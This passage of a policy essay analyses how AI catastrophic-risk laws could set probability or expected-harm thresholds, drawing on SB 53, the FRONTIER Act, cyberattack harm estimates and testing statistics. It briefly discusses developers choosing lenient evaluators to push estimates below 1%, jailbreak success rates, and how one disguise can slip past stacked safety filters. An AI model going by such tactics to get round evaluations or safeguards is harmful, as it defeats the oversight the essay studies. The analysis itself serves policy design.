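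PC Gamer quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as saying that AI companies need to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark himself estimates a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That estimate would exceed the law's threshold whether it was set at 1% or one in a million.

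The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the test went ahead because Compton had calculated the chance at slightly under one in three million. The novelist Pearl S. Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. That limit is about nine times the figure people now repeat, but it is a real example of someone choosing a maximum probability for the end of the world.

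A 1% threshold has no prominent advocate in AI law, but it is a convenient round number and may sound small. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a hypothetical taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. People accept a 1% chance of death in a serious operation, but they expect a large benefit and have agreed to the risk themselves.

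### What a number would achieve

With a fixed threshold such as 1%, companies would know in advance what probability the law requires, and two developers with the same 0.3% estimate could not reach different conclusions, as they can with "material". But developers can't measure this probability the way drivers can measure their speed, so a developer that estimated 0.3% would not know whether a court would accept its figure or an opposing expert's estimate of 2%.

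Numbers could also make companies' claims easier to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help for someone making a biological weapon, because regulators cannot enforce them consistently without quantities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that if outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weaker one while claiming to match its competitors. Those competitors then face pressure to weaken theirs.

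They propose a common minimum and a shared method of measurement, but setting a probability of 1% provides only the minimum. To estimate how much harm AI adds to cybercrime, for example, a company first needs a figure for existing harm. Anterola and colleagues use a global estimate of about $500 billion a year, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, a thirtieth as much. If two companies each started from a different one of these figures, they could reach very different results for identical models. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical minimum.

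The best argument for fixing a number is that elected officials or regulators would then decide how much risk the public should bear. Behrens and Özcan found that governments make this decision for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies then have to show they comply. AI companies mostly set their own limits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the number, and that setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to rationalise a release. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such limits.

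A single figure cannot take account of a model's benefits, as the "unreasonable risk" test can. The same threshold would apply to a model that speeds up the search for new medicines and to one that makes slightly better videos. Legislators would also have to defend the figure in public, and few would want to explain why a 0.9% annual chance of mass death falls outside a law on catastrophic risk. They may prefer the word "material" partly because it does not require that explanation.

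Finally, a number would exclude very unlikely scenarios. A developer could disregard a chain of events with a one-in-a-billion chance without asking a lawyer whether it was "foreseeable". But a number would not reliably exclude speculation. A 0.5% estimate might rest on months of laboratory tests and good intelligence about terrorist groups, while a 5% estimate might be a guess. A 1% threshold would exclude the first scenario and include the second. To exclude speculation, legislators could instead require evidence that each step in a scenario is possible.

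### Twenty models just below the line

A threshold for each model says nothing about the risk from all of them. Suppose 20 models each have an annual chance of just under 1% of contributing to a catastrophe, so that the law covers none of them. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If 20 models each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 87%. To keep the combined yearly chance below 1%, each model's chance would have to stay below about 0.05%.

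The dangers may well not be independent. If the same terrorist group could use any of the 20 models and needs only one, the models share a single 1% danger and the total is close to 1%. If no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same year, the total is 20%. The true figure would lie between these, and a developer that knows only about its own model cannot work it out.

A clause that counts only added risk also has a problem when several models pose the same danger. If 20 models could help the same group equally well, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because the group would use another. Each developer could truthfully report an added risk near zero, even if the 20 models together had raised the chance of an attack by one percentage point.

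### The same line for 51 injuries and extinction

A flat 1% threshold applies equally to an attack that injures 51 people and to human extinction. A model with a 0.9% annual chance of ending humanity would fall outside the definition. If that chance stayed the same for a century, the cumulative chance of extinction would be about 60%. A 0.9% annual chance of killing some 8 billion people amounts to about 72 million expected deaths a year, while a 1% chance of 51 injuries amounts to about half an expected injury.

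A 1% threshold is lenient even for the smaller disasters. Britain's limit for an industrial accident with 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%, which is 50 times stricter. Regulators will hardly ever tolerate a risk above the British limit, while the 1% clause only determines which risks a developer has to examine. The 1% threshold ought to be the lower of the two, because developers should have to examine some risks that are too small to forbid.

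One could defend 1% for accidents with 50 deaths because the British limit applies to one site, while a frontier model may have users in almost every country. Fifty British sites exactly at the limit would together have about a 1% chance of such an accident each year. But this argument doesn't justify 1% for extinction, for which Russell's limit is a million times stricter.

### Splitting one danger into several

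Suppose a model has a 3% annual chance of contributing to a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. If the developer lists the danger separately for each of five pathogens, with a 0.6% chance each, no entry reaches 1%. Dividing each entry again by type of attacker would make the numbers even smaller. A developer could do this in good faith, because risk assessors normally divide a danger into scenarios to study it. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, would partly correct for this by making a threshold stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period.

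Philosophers face the same problem when they debate whether people may ignore very small probabilities. One reason to ignore them is that a stranger could otherwise justify any demand by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, a threshold 100 times lower than 1%. That was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and Buffon observed that such men don't worry about it.

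Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), answered with an example about nuclear engineers who ignore every chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors and components, people will soon have taken that risk a million times, and there will probably be a catastrophe, but engineers who consider each component separately would never see a reason to act.

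The philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses one way round the problem, called "tail discounting", which ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, if their combined probability is tiny. Dividing an outcome into parts then makes no difference, because the parts stay together in the ranking. The fuller clause similarly requires a combined estimate of the chance of "one or more incidents", so the risks from the five pathogens add up to about 3%, however the developer lists them. But tail discounting with a 1% cut-off would still ignore a 0.9% chance of extinction, so it doesn't solve the problem of severity.

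### Reasons not to look

A cut-off can discourage developers from studying a risk. Suppose a developer's rough estimate is 0.5%, and a $2 million study would have a 30% chance of raising it above 1%. The developer would take on new duties if the estimate rose above 1%, and its legal position would stay the same otherwise. A company that cares only about its legal costs would not run the study.

The last sentence of the fuller clause reverses this incentive. It counts the risk as catastrophic unless an evaluator is 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, so a developer that knows little about the risk remains covered by the law until it has good evidence. The drawback is that almost every developer would be covered at first. With current evidence, many would remain covered, and the clause would then work much like SB 53's 50-person floor with no likelihood condition.

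The developer would also have a new reason to look for evaluators and methods that produce low figures. Koessler and colleagues count the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main arguments against risk thresholds. A small choice can bring an estimate below 1%. For example, an estimate of 1.1% that assumes five groups a year might attempt an attack falls to 0.88% if the analyst assumes four, which is equally plausible. A regulator with enough reports could look for a suspicious cluster of estimates just below 1%, but so few companies develop frontier models that a pattern might take years to appear.

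For a related reason, Raman and colleagues would treat a small increase in risk as a reason to investigate further, and set the threshold for intolerable risk higher. They want to protect honest measurement. A company with sensitive tests will find small increases that a careless competitor misses, so treating any detectable increase as intolerable would penalize the careful company for its better tests.

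### Putting the number in guidance

Legislators could keep "material" in the statute and let an agency publish the probability it will normally apply, as the FAA does for aircraft. The agency could change the figure as evidence improved, and a developer with an unusual model could argue for different treatment. In California, legislators would probably have to give an agency this job, because SB 53's annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

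Guidance could also translate the probability into something easier to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when they make decisions. Suppose an agency chooses a limit of 0.02% a year, the British figure. It estimates that five groups a year would try to use a model to make a weapon, and that a model with a particular skill would give each group a 1-in-1,000 chance of hurting more than 50 people. The risk is about

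5 × 0.1% = 0.5% a year

which is 25 times the limit. A developer whose model has that skill would therefore need safeguards that stop at least 96% of the attempts.

An inspector can test for the skill and measure how often people get past the safeguards. The annual chance of an attack is far harder to observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable safeguard threshold, and found no company that specified one. The estimates of five groups and a 1-in-1,000 chance would still be uncertain, but the agency would use the same estimates for all developers, so no company could gain by choosing more convenient assumptions than its rivals.

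### Limiting the total

A limit on the combined risk from all of a developer's models would stop the developer from dividing one danger among several products. It would not limit the industry's total risk, because ten developers that each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would together have a chance of almost 10%.

A limit for the whole industry would close that gap, but someone would have to divide it, as aviation regulators did with their overall accident rate. If an agency divided 1% equally among 20 models, each would get 0.05%. If the number of models then doubled, each share would fall to 0.025%, and a developer could exceed its share because competitors had released more models. Equal shares per model would also favour a company that released many models over a company that released one.

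Any total has to include dangers that nobody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot yet conceive of some harmful events from frontier AI, and that someone normally has to describe an event before assigning it a probability. A regulator could reserve part of the limit for such events, for example by requiring the listed scenarios to total no more than half of it. The size of the reserve would be a judgement, but having no reserve would amount to assuming that the list is complete.

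### Tightening the limit as the harm grows

A drafter could deal with severity by setting a lower probability for each larger band of harm:

| Casualties in one incident | Annual probability at which the risk counts |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.01% |
| More than 500,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

Under this approach, model B from the earlier comparison would count again, because its 0.01% chance of a million deaths is 100 times the limit for its band. Model A, with a 2% chance of 60 deaths, would also count, but model C would not, because its 200 deaths a year happen in separate incidents.

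No evaluator could show with much confidence that a risk was below one in a million, so in practice developers would have to assess every credible way their models could contribute to a disaster of that size. That is sensible for a law about catastrophes, but it means the probability threshold would matter mostly in the lowest band, where the harm is smallest.

Bands also leave gaps. A 0.9% chance of 4,900 casualties would not count, although it amounts to 44 expected casualties a year, while a 1% chance of 51 casualties would count with an expected half a casualty. A continuous probability limit of 0.5/N, where N is the number of casualties, would remove the gaps. A single possible incident would then count whenever its probability multiplied by its casualties reached 0.5 a year, so a drafter could replace the separate probability threshold with a limit on expected harm.

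## Using expected harm

Judges multiplied the chance of a harm by its size long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. In the best-known case, the crew of a tug in New York harbour accidentally set a barge, the *Anna C*, adrift in January 1944. It hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, which belonged to the US government. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have noticed the leak and called for help in time to save it.

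Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), he wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if she did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

For example, if a bargee costs $10 a day, and an unattended barge has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a $25,000 loss, the expected loss is $25 a day, so the owner should pay for the bargee. Strictly, only the loss that the precaution would prevent should count. A bargee who could save the barge only a third of the time would prevent about $8 of expected loss a day, less than the $10 cost.

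Hand put no figures into the formula when he held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that attempts to quantify the factors are useful, if at all, "only to center attention" on the one that decides the case.

### From past conduct to a regulated risk

A court applies the Hand formula to one omitted precaution after one accident. A definition of catastrophic risk has to cover every way a model might cause harm, before any harm has happened, so the single product P × L becomes a sum of such products over many possible events.

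The definition should also leave out the burden of taking precautions. Suppose a model causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the only effective precaution is to withdraw it, at a cost of $50 billion. If a regulator values preventing a death at $13 million, close to the figures US agencies have used for safety rules, the expected harm is $13 billion. Under the Hand formula, the developer is not negligent if it keeps selling the model. If the definition made the same comparison, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the developer would not have to disclose it. The definition should instead compare expected harm with a fixed limit and leave the cost of precautions to the rules on what the developer must do.

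A mistaken estimate also matters more in a definition than in a lawsuit, where both sides present evidence and an error affects one case. Under a definition, the developer makes the first estimate, and if it is below the limit, perhaps nobody else will ever check it. If the harm is large enough, a later lawsuit can't compensate for it either, because no company could pay damages for a million deaths.

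### A guide for setting capability thresholds

An expected-harm figure puts different dangers in the same unit, which helps if companies use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. If a company can spend $5 million on a safeguard that prevents 0.5 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks, or on one that prevents three from biological attacks, the second is clearly the better choice. A company that has only a capability threshold for hacking and another for biology can't make that comparison, and may unknowingly set one at a much higher level of risk than the other.

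Koessler and colleagues don't want the estimate alone to determine a company's decision, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. If the estimate exceeds a risk threshold, the company might instead have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability was very beneficial. This is sensible advice for a company's own planning but would make a weak legal rule, because a company that disliked an estimate could usually find a reason to distrust it.

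Anterola and colleagues credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the natural unit for thresholds on misuse. This slightly overstates the recommendation. Koessler and colleagues treat an expected value as one possible form of risk threshold, and note that regulators, at least for deaths, more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity. The F-N criteria for industrial sites are an example.

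### Calculating the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues have published one of the most detailed attempts to calculate expected harm for an AI model. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and add up the differences.

Their example is a scenario in which the public can use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, through an online interface. They divide the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime without AI among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assume the model leads to additional attempts with their own success rate.

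| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords and accounts | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
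| Attacks through a software supplier | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |
| Four other kinds | | | | | $21.5 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The model adds 16 million phishing attempts (20% of 80 million). If 12% of them succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

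The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%. Replacing the 60% with 8.4% for both kinds of attack that use it would cut the total to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and adjusted the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. Those rows imply about seven attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more each, even without AI, which looks too high given how rare publicly known attacks on that scale have been.

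The calculation counts only additional attempts, so it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If AI raised the success rate of all phishing from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives to defenders, who already use it widely against phishing and common malware. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the simpler kinds of attack, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

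The result depends heavily on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights would double the harm, to about $136 billion a year. They assume that safety filters would reduce it to $39 billion, and restricting access to vetted customers to $0.3 billion. They stress that nobody has measured these effects. But if the pattern is roughly right, a definition based on expected harm could cover a model when anyone can use it and exclude the same model when only vetted customers can. The developer would have to redo the calculation whenever it changed the terms of access.

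### A large total with few catastrophes in it

Anterola and colleagues use SB 53's $1 billion figure as a yearly reference point, but warn that a total above it does not mean a model meets the law's single-incident test, because their total combines many separate attacks. About 73% of the total comes from small-scale crime such as phishing, email fraud and common malware.

Their inputs show how different the two measures are. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average harm above $1 billion per success, and together they add less than $10 million to the $67.9 billion total. The expected number of extra successes of these two kinds is

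60 × 2% × 0.2% + 12 × 2% × 0.1% ≈ 0.0026 a year

or about one every 380 years. On those figures, a model that adds almost $68 billion a year in expected harm has only about a 0.26% annual chance of adding a billion-dollar attack, so a 1% probability threshold would exclude it. The 0.26% may be too low, because harm per success is itself an average. The inputs also imply 0.35 extra successful attacks a year through software suppliers, at $500 million each on average. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, they alone would add 3.5 percentage points.

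An expected-harm limit of $1 billion a year would also do little to separate dangerous hacking models from ordinary ones, because both would far exceed it. If a model never completed the simulated attack and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, its total would still be $49.9 billion. The total for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed the attack twice in ten attempts, is $55.9 billion.

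Anterola and colleagues ultimately propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Extra safeguards would apply once a model with a fixed computing budget can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Their expected-harm calculation mostly helps explain which kinds of access need scrutiny, which is close to the supporting role Koessler and colleagues had in mind.

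### Too little evidence on biology

Anterola and colleagues also applied this method to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but did not get a number. Analysts can compare their inputs for cybercrime with surveys, breach reports and tests, but there are almost no recorded attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed the success rate, and the harm per success is hypothetical.

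They could describe only the structure of the calculation. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to release, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, it doubles the overall chance, and better planning advice cannot raise it further. Most existing tests measure planning and laboratory knowledge, but the main obstacles are physical materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers every stage, is accepted across companies, and has not already been mastered by the best models.

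They did sketch a possible future threshold, which would apply when expert estimates showed that a model had raised the chance of success by a set factor, such as two, mainly at the physical and practical stages. They aimed it at mass-casualty attacks, so it would miss some of the smaller ones that SB 53 covers with its 50-person floor.

Google DeepMind's safety framework shows that a company can use expected harm without setting a numerical threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the September 2025 version sets its cyber and weapons thresholds at the point where a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" implies a comparison with a world without the model, and "expected" implies weighing severity by likelihood. "Severe scale" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the average yearly harm must be large, so a wave of phishing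 might qualify, or that each event included in the average must be large, so it would not. OpenAI's framework bases its threshold on what a model can do rather than on expected harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

### Weighing benefits in the FRONTIER Act

The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives) requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a version of expected harm with benefits included. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in July 2026 that it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer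 had reached the floor.

The benefit test isn't very clear. It doesn't specify which benefits count, how to compare money with deaths, or how far the benefits must exceed the risk. In its 2018 AI principles, Google similarly promised to proceed with a materially risky application only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues called that a very vague risk threshold, and the bill omits the word "substantially".

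In this comparison, benefits of any kind and size seem to count, from a new medicine to a few minutes saved on an email. Only catastrophic risks count against them, so model C's 200 separate deaths a year would be left out. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so a developer might exclude a very unlikely disaster before making the comparison, even if it accounts for most of the expected harm.

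Under the test, a developer can also skip cheap precautions. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and causes 1,000 expected deaths, or $13 billion of harm if each death is valued at $13 million. A $10 million filter would prevent 900 of those deaths. Under the Hand formula, omitting the filter is negligent, because the filter costs far less than the $11.7 billion of harm it would prevent. Under the bill, the benefits already outweigh the risk, so the precautions are adequate without the filter. A drafter could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

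Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, objects that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis for a high-risk model. ARI's president, Brad Carson, says in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies have a strong incentive to release such a model. He credits the bill with letting the government halt a model, but thinks Congress should seriously debate whether the developer should make the initial decision.

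The bill requires licensed outside verifiers to report on the largest developers' precautions at least every six months and recommend corrections. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to fail the benefit test. But the developer still decides whether to release a model, and the bill's penalties for breaking the verification rules do not cover failing the test. Each verifier also proposes its own methods for government approval, so two verifiers could value the same benefits differently. Carson's criticism is right about the release decision, but it leaves out the outside review of the developer's reasoning.

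### Rare disasters can dominate the average

An average can depend mostly on events that almost never happen. Wars, earthquakes and epidemics often roughly follow a power law, in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. If every event kills at least 50 people, the chance that an event kills more than n is

P(N > n) = (50/n)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly large events become rare. With an exponent of 2, events that kill more than 500 people make up 1% of the total. With an exponent of 1, they make up 10%. The average number of deaths per event is

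average = 50 × α / (α − 1)

provided α is above 1. At 1 or below, the average has no upper bound. The reason is easiest to see at exactly 1. Events with 500 to 5,000 deaths are then a tenth as common as those with 50 to 500, but ten times as deadly, so both groups add the same amount to the average, about 115 deaths. So does every further tenfold step.

In reality no event can kill more people than are alive. The last column counts anything larger as 8 billion deaths.

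| Exponent | Half of events kill fewer than | Average with no maximum | Average with a maximum of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 94 | 550 | 474 |
| 1 | 100 | Unbounded | 995 |
| 0.5 | 200 | Unbounded | 1.26 million |

The typical event hardly changes across the first three rows, but the average rises sharply. With an exponent of 1.1 and no maximum, about 37% of the average comes from events that kill more than a million people, although only one event in 54,000 is that large. A regulator that averaged the first hundred events would probably see no event that large, and would get an average well below the true 550.

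The choice of exponent could decide whether a law covers a model. Suppose a model has a 2% annual chance of contributing to such an event, and the law's limit is ten expected deaths a year. An exponent of 2 gives two expected deaths a year, which excludes the model. An exponent of 1.1 gives 11, which includes it, and an exponent of 1.05 gives 21. Nobody has the records of AI disasters needed to tell which exponent is right.

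There are some reasons to expect heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes stay fairly likely. A computer worm or a pathogen can spread by itself, so the same initial failure might harm a few people or millions. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical model in which an AI system causes no loss until a property such as its computing resources passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state, and under certain conditions the losses follow something close to a power law. The model shows how a heavy tail could arise, but it assumes that losses can become extremely large after the jump, uses no data from real AI systems, and does not estimate the power law's exponent.

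### Weitzman's argument and the replies

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could undermine ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Scientists had limited evidence about how much the planet would warm, so they were unsure of both the average outcome and the spread around it. Allowing for a wide spread makes extreme warming more likely than a single best estimate of the spread would suggest. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a loss hurts people more the poorer they already are. In his model, the hurt grows without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected loss then becomes infinite, and society should pay almost any price to reduce the risk slightly.

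Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He argued that the answer depends mostly on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be, which the evidence can't settle. He did not recommend spending everything on climate policy.

Part of the argument applies directly to expected deaths. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that the exponent is 2, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.5. Using the averages with a maximum of 8 billion deaths, the overall average is

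0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,260,000 ≈ 12,700 deaths per event

A 1% doubt about the exponent has made the average more than 100 times higher.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result needs special assumptions. If people regarded the worst outcomes as infinitely bad, they would spend almost everything they had to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, and they clearly do not. Robert Pindyck of MIT argued that once an analyst puts an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, a heavy tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. The amount worth spending then depends on that limit and the overall chance of severe outcomes.

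Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so expected deaths are never infinite. This solves the mathematical problem but is little practical help to a regulator, because 8 billion is so large. If the law covered any model with at least ten expected deaths a year, a one-in-800-million annual chance of human extinction would be enough to bring a model into scope. No developer could prove that its model's risk was lower than that. If the law excluded such small chances, its drafter would again have to defend a probability threshold.

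A drafter could limit the effect of extreme cases by counting at most, say, 100,000 deaths per event. Expected harm would then depend mainly on events with more evidence behind them. But an attack that kills 100,000 people would count the same as human extinction, so the law would need a separate rule for the largest disasters, such as a duty to assess every credible way one could happen.

### Adding up small harms

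Under an expected-harm limit, a model can count as catastrophic even if it never causes a catastrophe. Model C causes 200 separate deaths a year, which is 20 times a limit of ten. In the cyber calculation, expected losses from phishing alone are 19 times a limit of $1 billion a year, with each victim losing $10,000.

Someone who cares only about total harm would accept this. Two hundred separate deaths are as bad for the victims and their families as two hundred deaths in one event, and a law that ignores the separate ones may direct safety work to the wrong place. But other laws already deal with scattered harms such as phishing, which would be out of place in a quarterly report on engineered pandemics.

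A drafter could count only incidents above the impact threshold:

E[H] = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ, for incidents where hᵢ is more than 50 casualties

Model C would then score zero, while model A would still have 1.2 expected deaths a year and model B would still have 100. If the same rule applied to money, with a floor of $1 billion per incident, and each success caused exactly the average harm for its type, the $67.9 billion in the cyber calculation would shrink to less than $10 million. The limit on expected harm would also have to be much lower than one that counted all harms.

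### Mass deaths and unequal risks

Expected harm treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as equal to ten disasters with 100 each. A drafter who thinks the single disaster is worse, as the former Dutch F-N guideline assumed, can give large events more weight by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1, such as 1.2:

one event with 1,000 deaths: 1,000^1.2 ≈ 3,981

ten events with 100 deaths each: 10 × 100^1.2 ≈ 2,512

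The single event now counts about 1.6 times as much. Regulators have no agreed weight to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

Giving extra weight to large events also makes the problem of heavy tails worse. With an exponent of 1.1 and no maximum, the ordinary average is 550 deaths, but the weighted average is infinite. A drafter who wants the law to reflect a special aversion to mass death therefore has even more reason to set a maximum or write a separate rule for the largest events.

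An average also doesn't show who might die. Ten expected deaths a year could mean a one-in-800-million risk for everyone on Earth, or a 1-in-1,000 risk for each of 10,000 people in one town. Most people would find the second much less fair, particularly if nobody in the town used the model. Other industries often also limit the risk to any one person, and Koessler and colleagues report that many set this limit at one in a million a year. They also mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

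Such limits are harder to apply to AI. The risk a chemical plant poses to its neighbours depends on how far away they live, but a cyberattack could hit almost any hospital in the world. A developer could still ask whether particular groups, such as patients who depend on networked medical equipment, face unusually high risks.

### Offsetting deaths with benefits

A law that counts benefits can allow a model expected to cause almost any number of deaths, if the model is useful enough. This is sometimes reasonable. Regulators approve medicines that kill a few patients because they save many more, and a law that ignored benefits might keep a life-saving model off the market. But unlike a patient, someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may have gained nothing from the model and had no say in its release.

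Developers can also exaggerate benefits at least as easily as they can understate risks. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a developer claims a 0.1% chance that its model will lead to a cure, it can count 10,000 expected lives saved each year. That would offset a 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The developer has a strong incentive to include the claim about cancer, though it may be no better supported than the most speculative disaster scenario.

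Shipping regulators have tried to make the comparison more systematic. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators used airline revenue to estimate the benefit society gets from aviation for each death it accepts, then applied the same ratio to ships. Auditors can check revenue, but using it to measure benefit would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and count sales of a harmful product as a benefit.

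Even an honest calculation can produce results that few people would accept. A one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, or $104 billion at $13 million per death. A widely used model could plausibly bring benefits worth more than that, and would then pass a test like the FRONTIER Act's, although the risk is 100 times Stuart Russell's more lenient limit. A drafter could prevent this by setting a maximum risk that applies regardless of benefits, and weighing benefits only when the risk is below it.

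## Whether the probabilities can be estimated

A 1% threshold and a limit on expected harm both require an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and someone must be able to defend that estimate to a regulator or a judge. Developers can test the model, ask forecasters, or break an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. Researchers have tried all three methods on AI. The results often differ by a factor of ten or more, and the range tends to include 1%.

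### What a clean test record proves

Take a developer that tries 300 times to get a model's help with a weapon and fails every time. The model may still help occasionally. One that helped in 1% of trials would get through 300 without a slip about 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that fits the record at that level of confidence satisfies

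(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and 30,000 support a limit of 0.01%. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires about 475 trials.

These rates are per trial, but a legal threshold would be per year. If people made 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, and every failure led to a catastrophe, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a million to keep the yearly chance under 1%. Showing that would take three million trials without a failure. In reality, most failures would not lead to a catastrophe because the attacker would still need materials and skill, but tests of the model don't measure how many attackers have them.

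Historical records have the same limits. Fifty years without a biological attack that killed thousands of people would show only that the annual chance was below about 6%, assuming the chance had stayed constant.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. The aviation standard for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that a flight-control program meets it, a manufacturer would need to run the program for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical test could establish such a low rate. The same year, the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will survive the next 1,000. Aircraft makers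 therefore don't include a failure rate for software errors in their safety calculations. Regulators instead expect them to use stricter methods of writing and checking software where a failure would be worse.

Backups add less protection when they tend to fail in the same situations. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI developers also stack safeguards. If three filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that a request gets past all three, but a disguise that gets past one filter may well get past the others.

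### Why AI trials are a poor sample

The 3/n formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Many AI tests reword a small number of scenarios. Suppose 3,000 clean trials consist of 100 scenarios in 30 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results for versions of the same scenario. They are then worth only about

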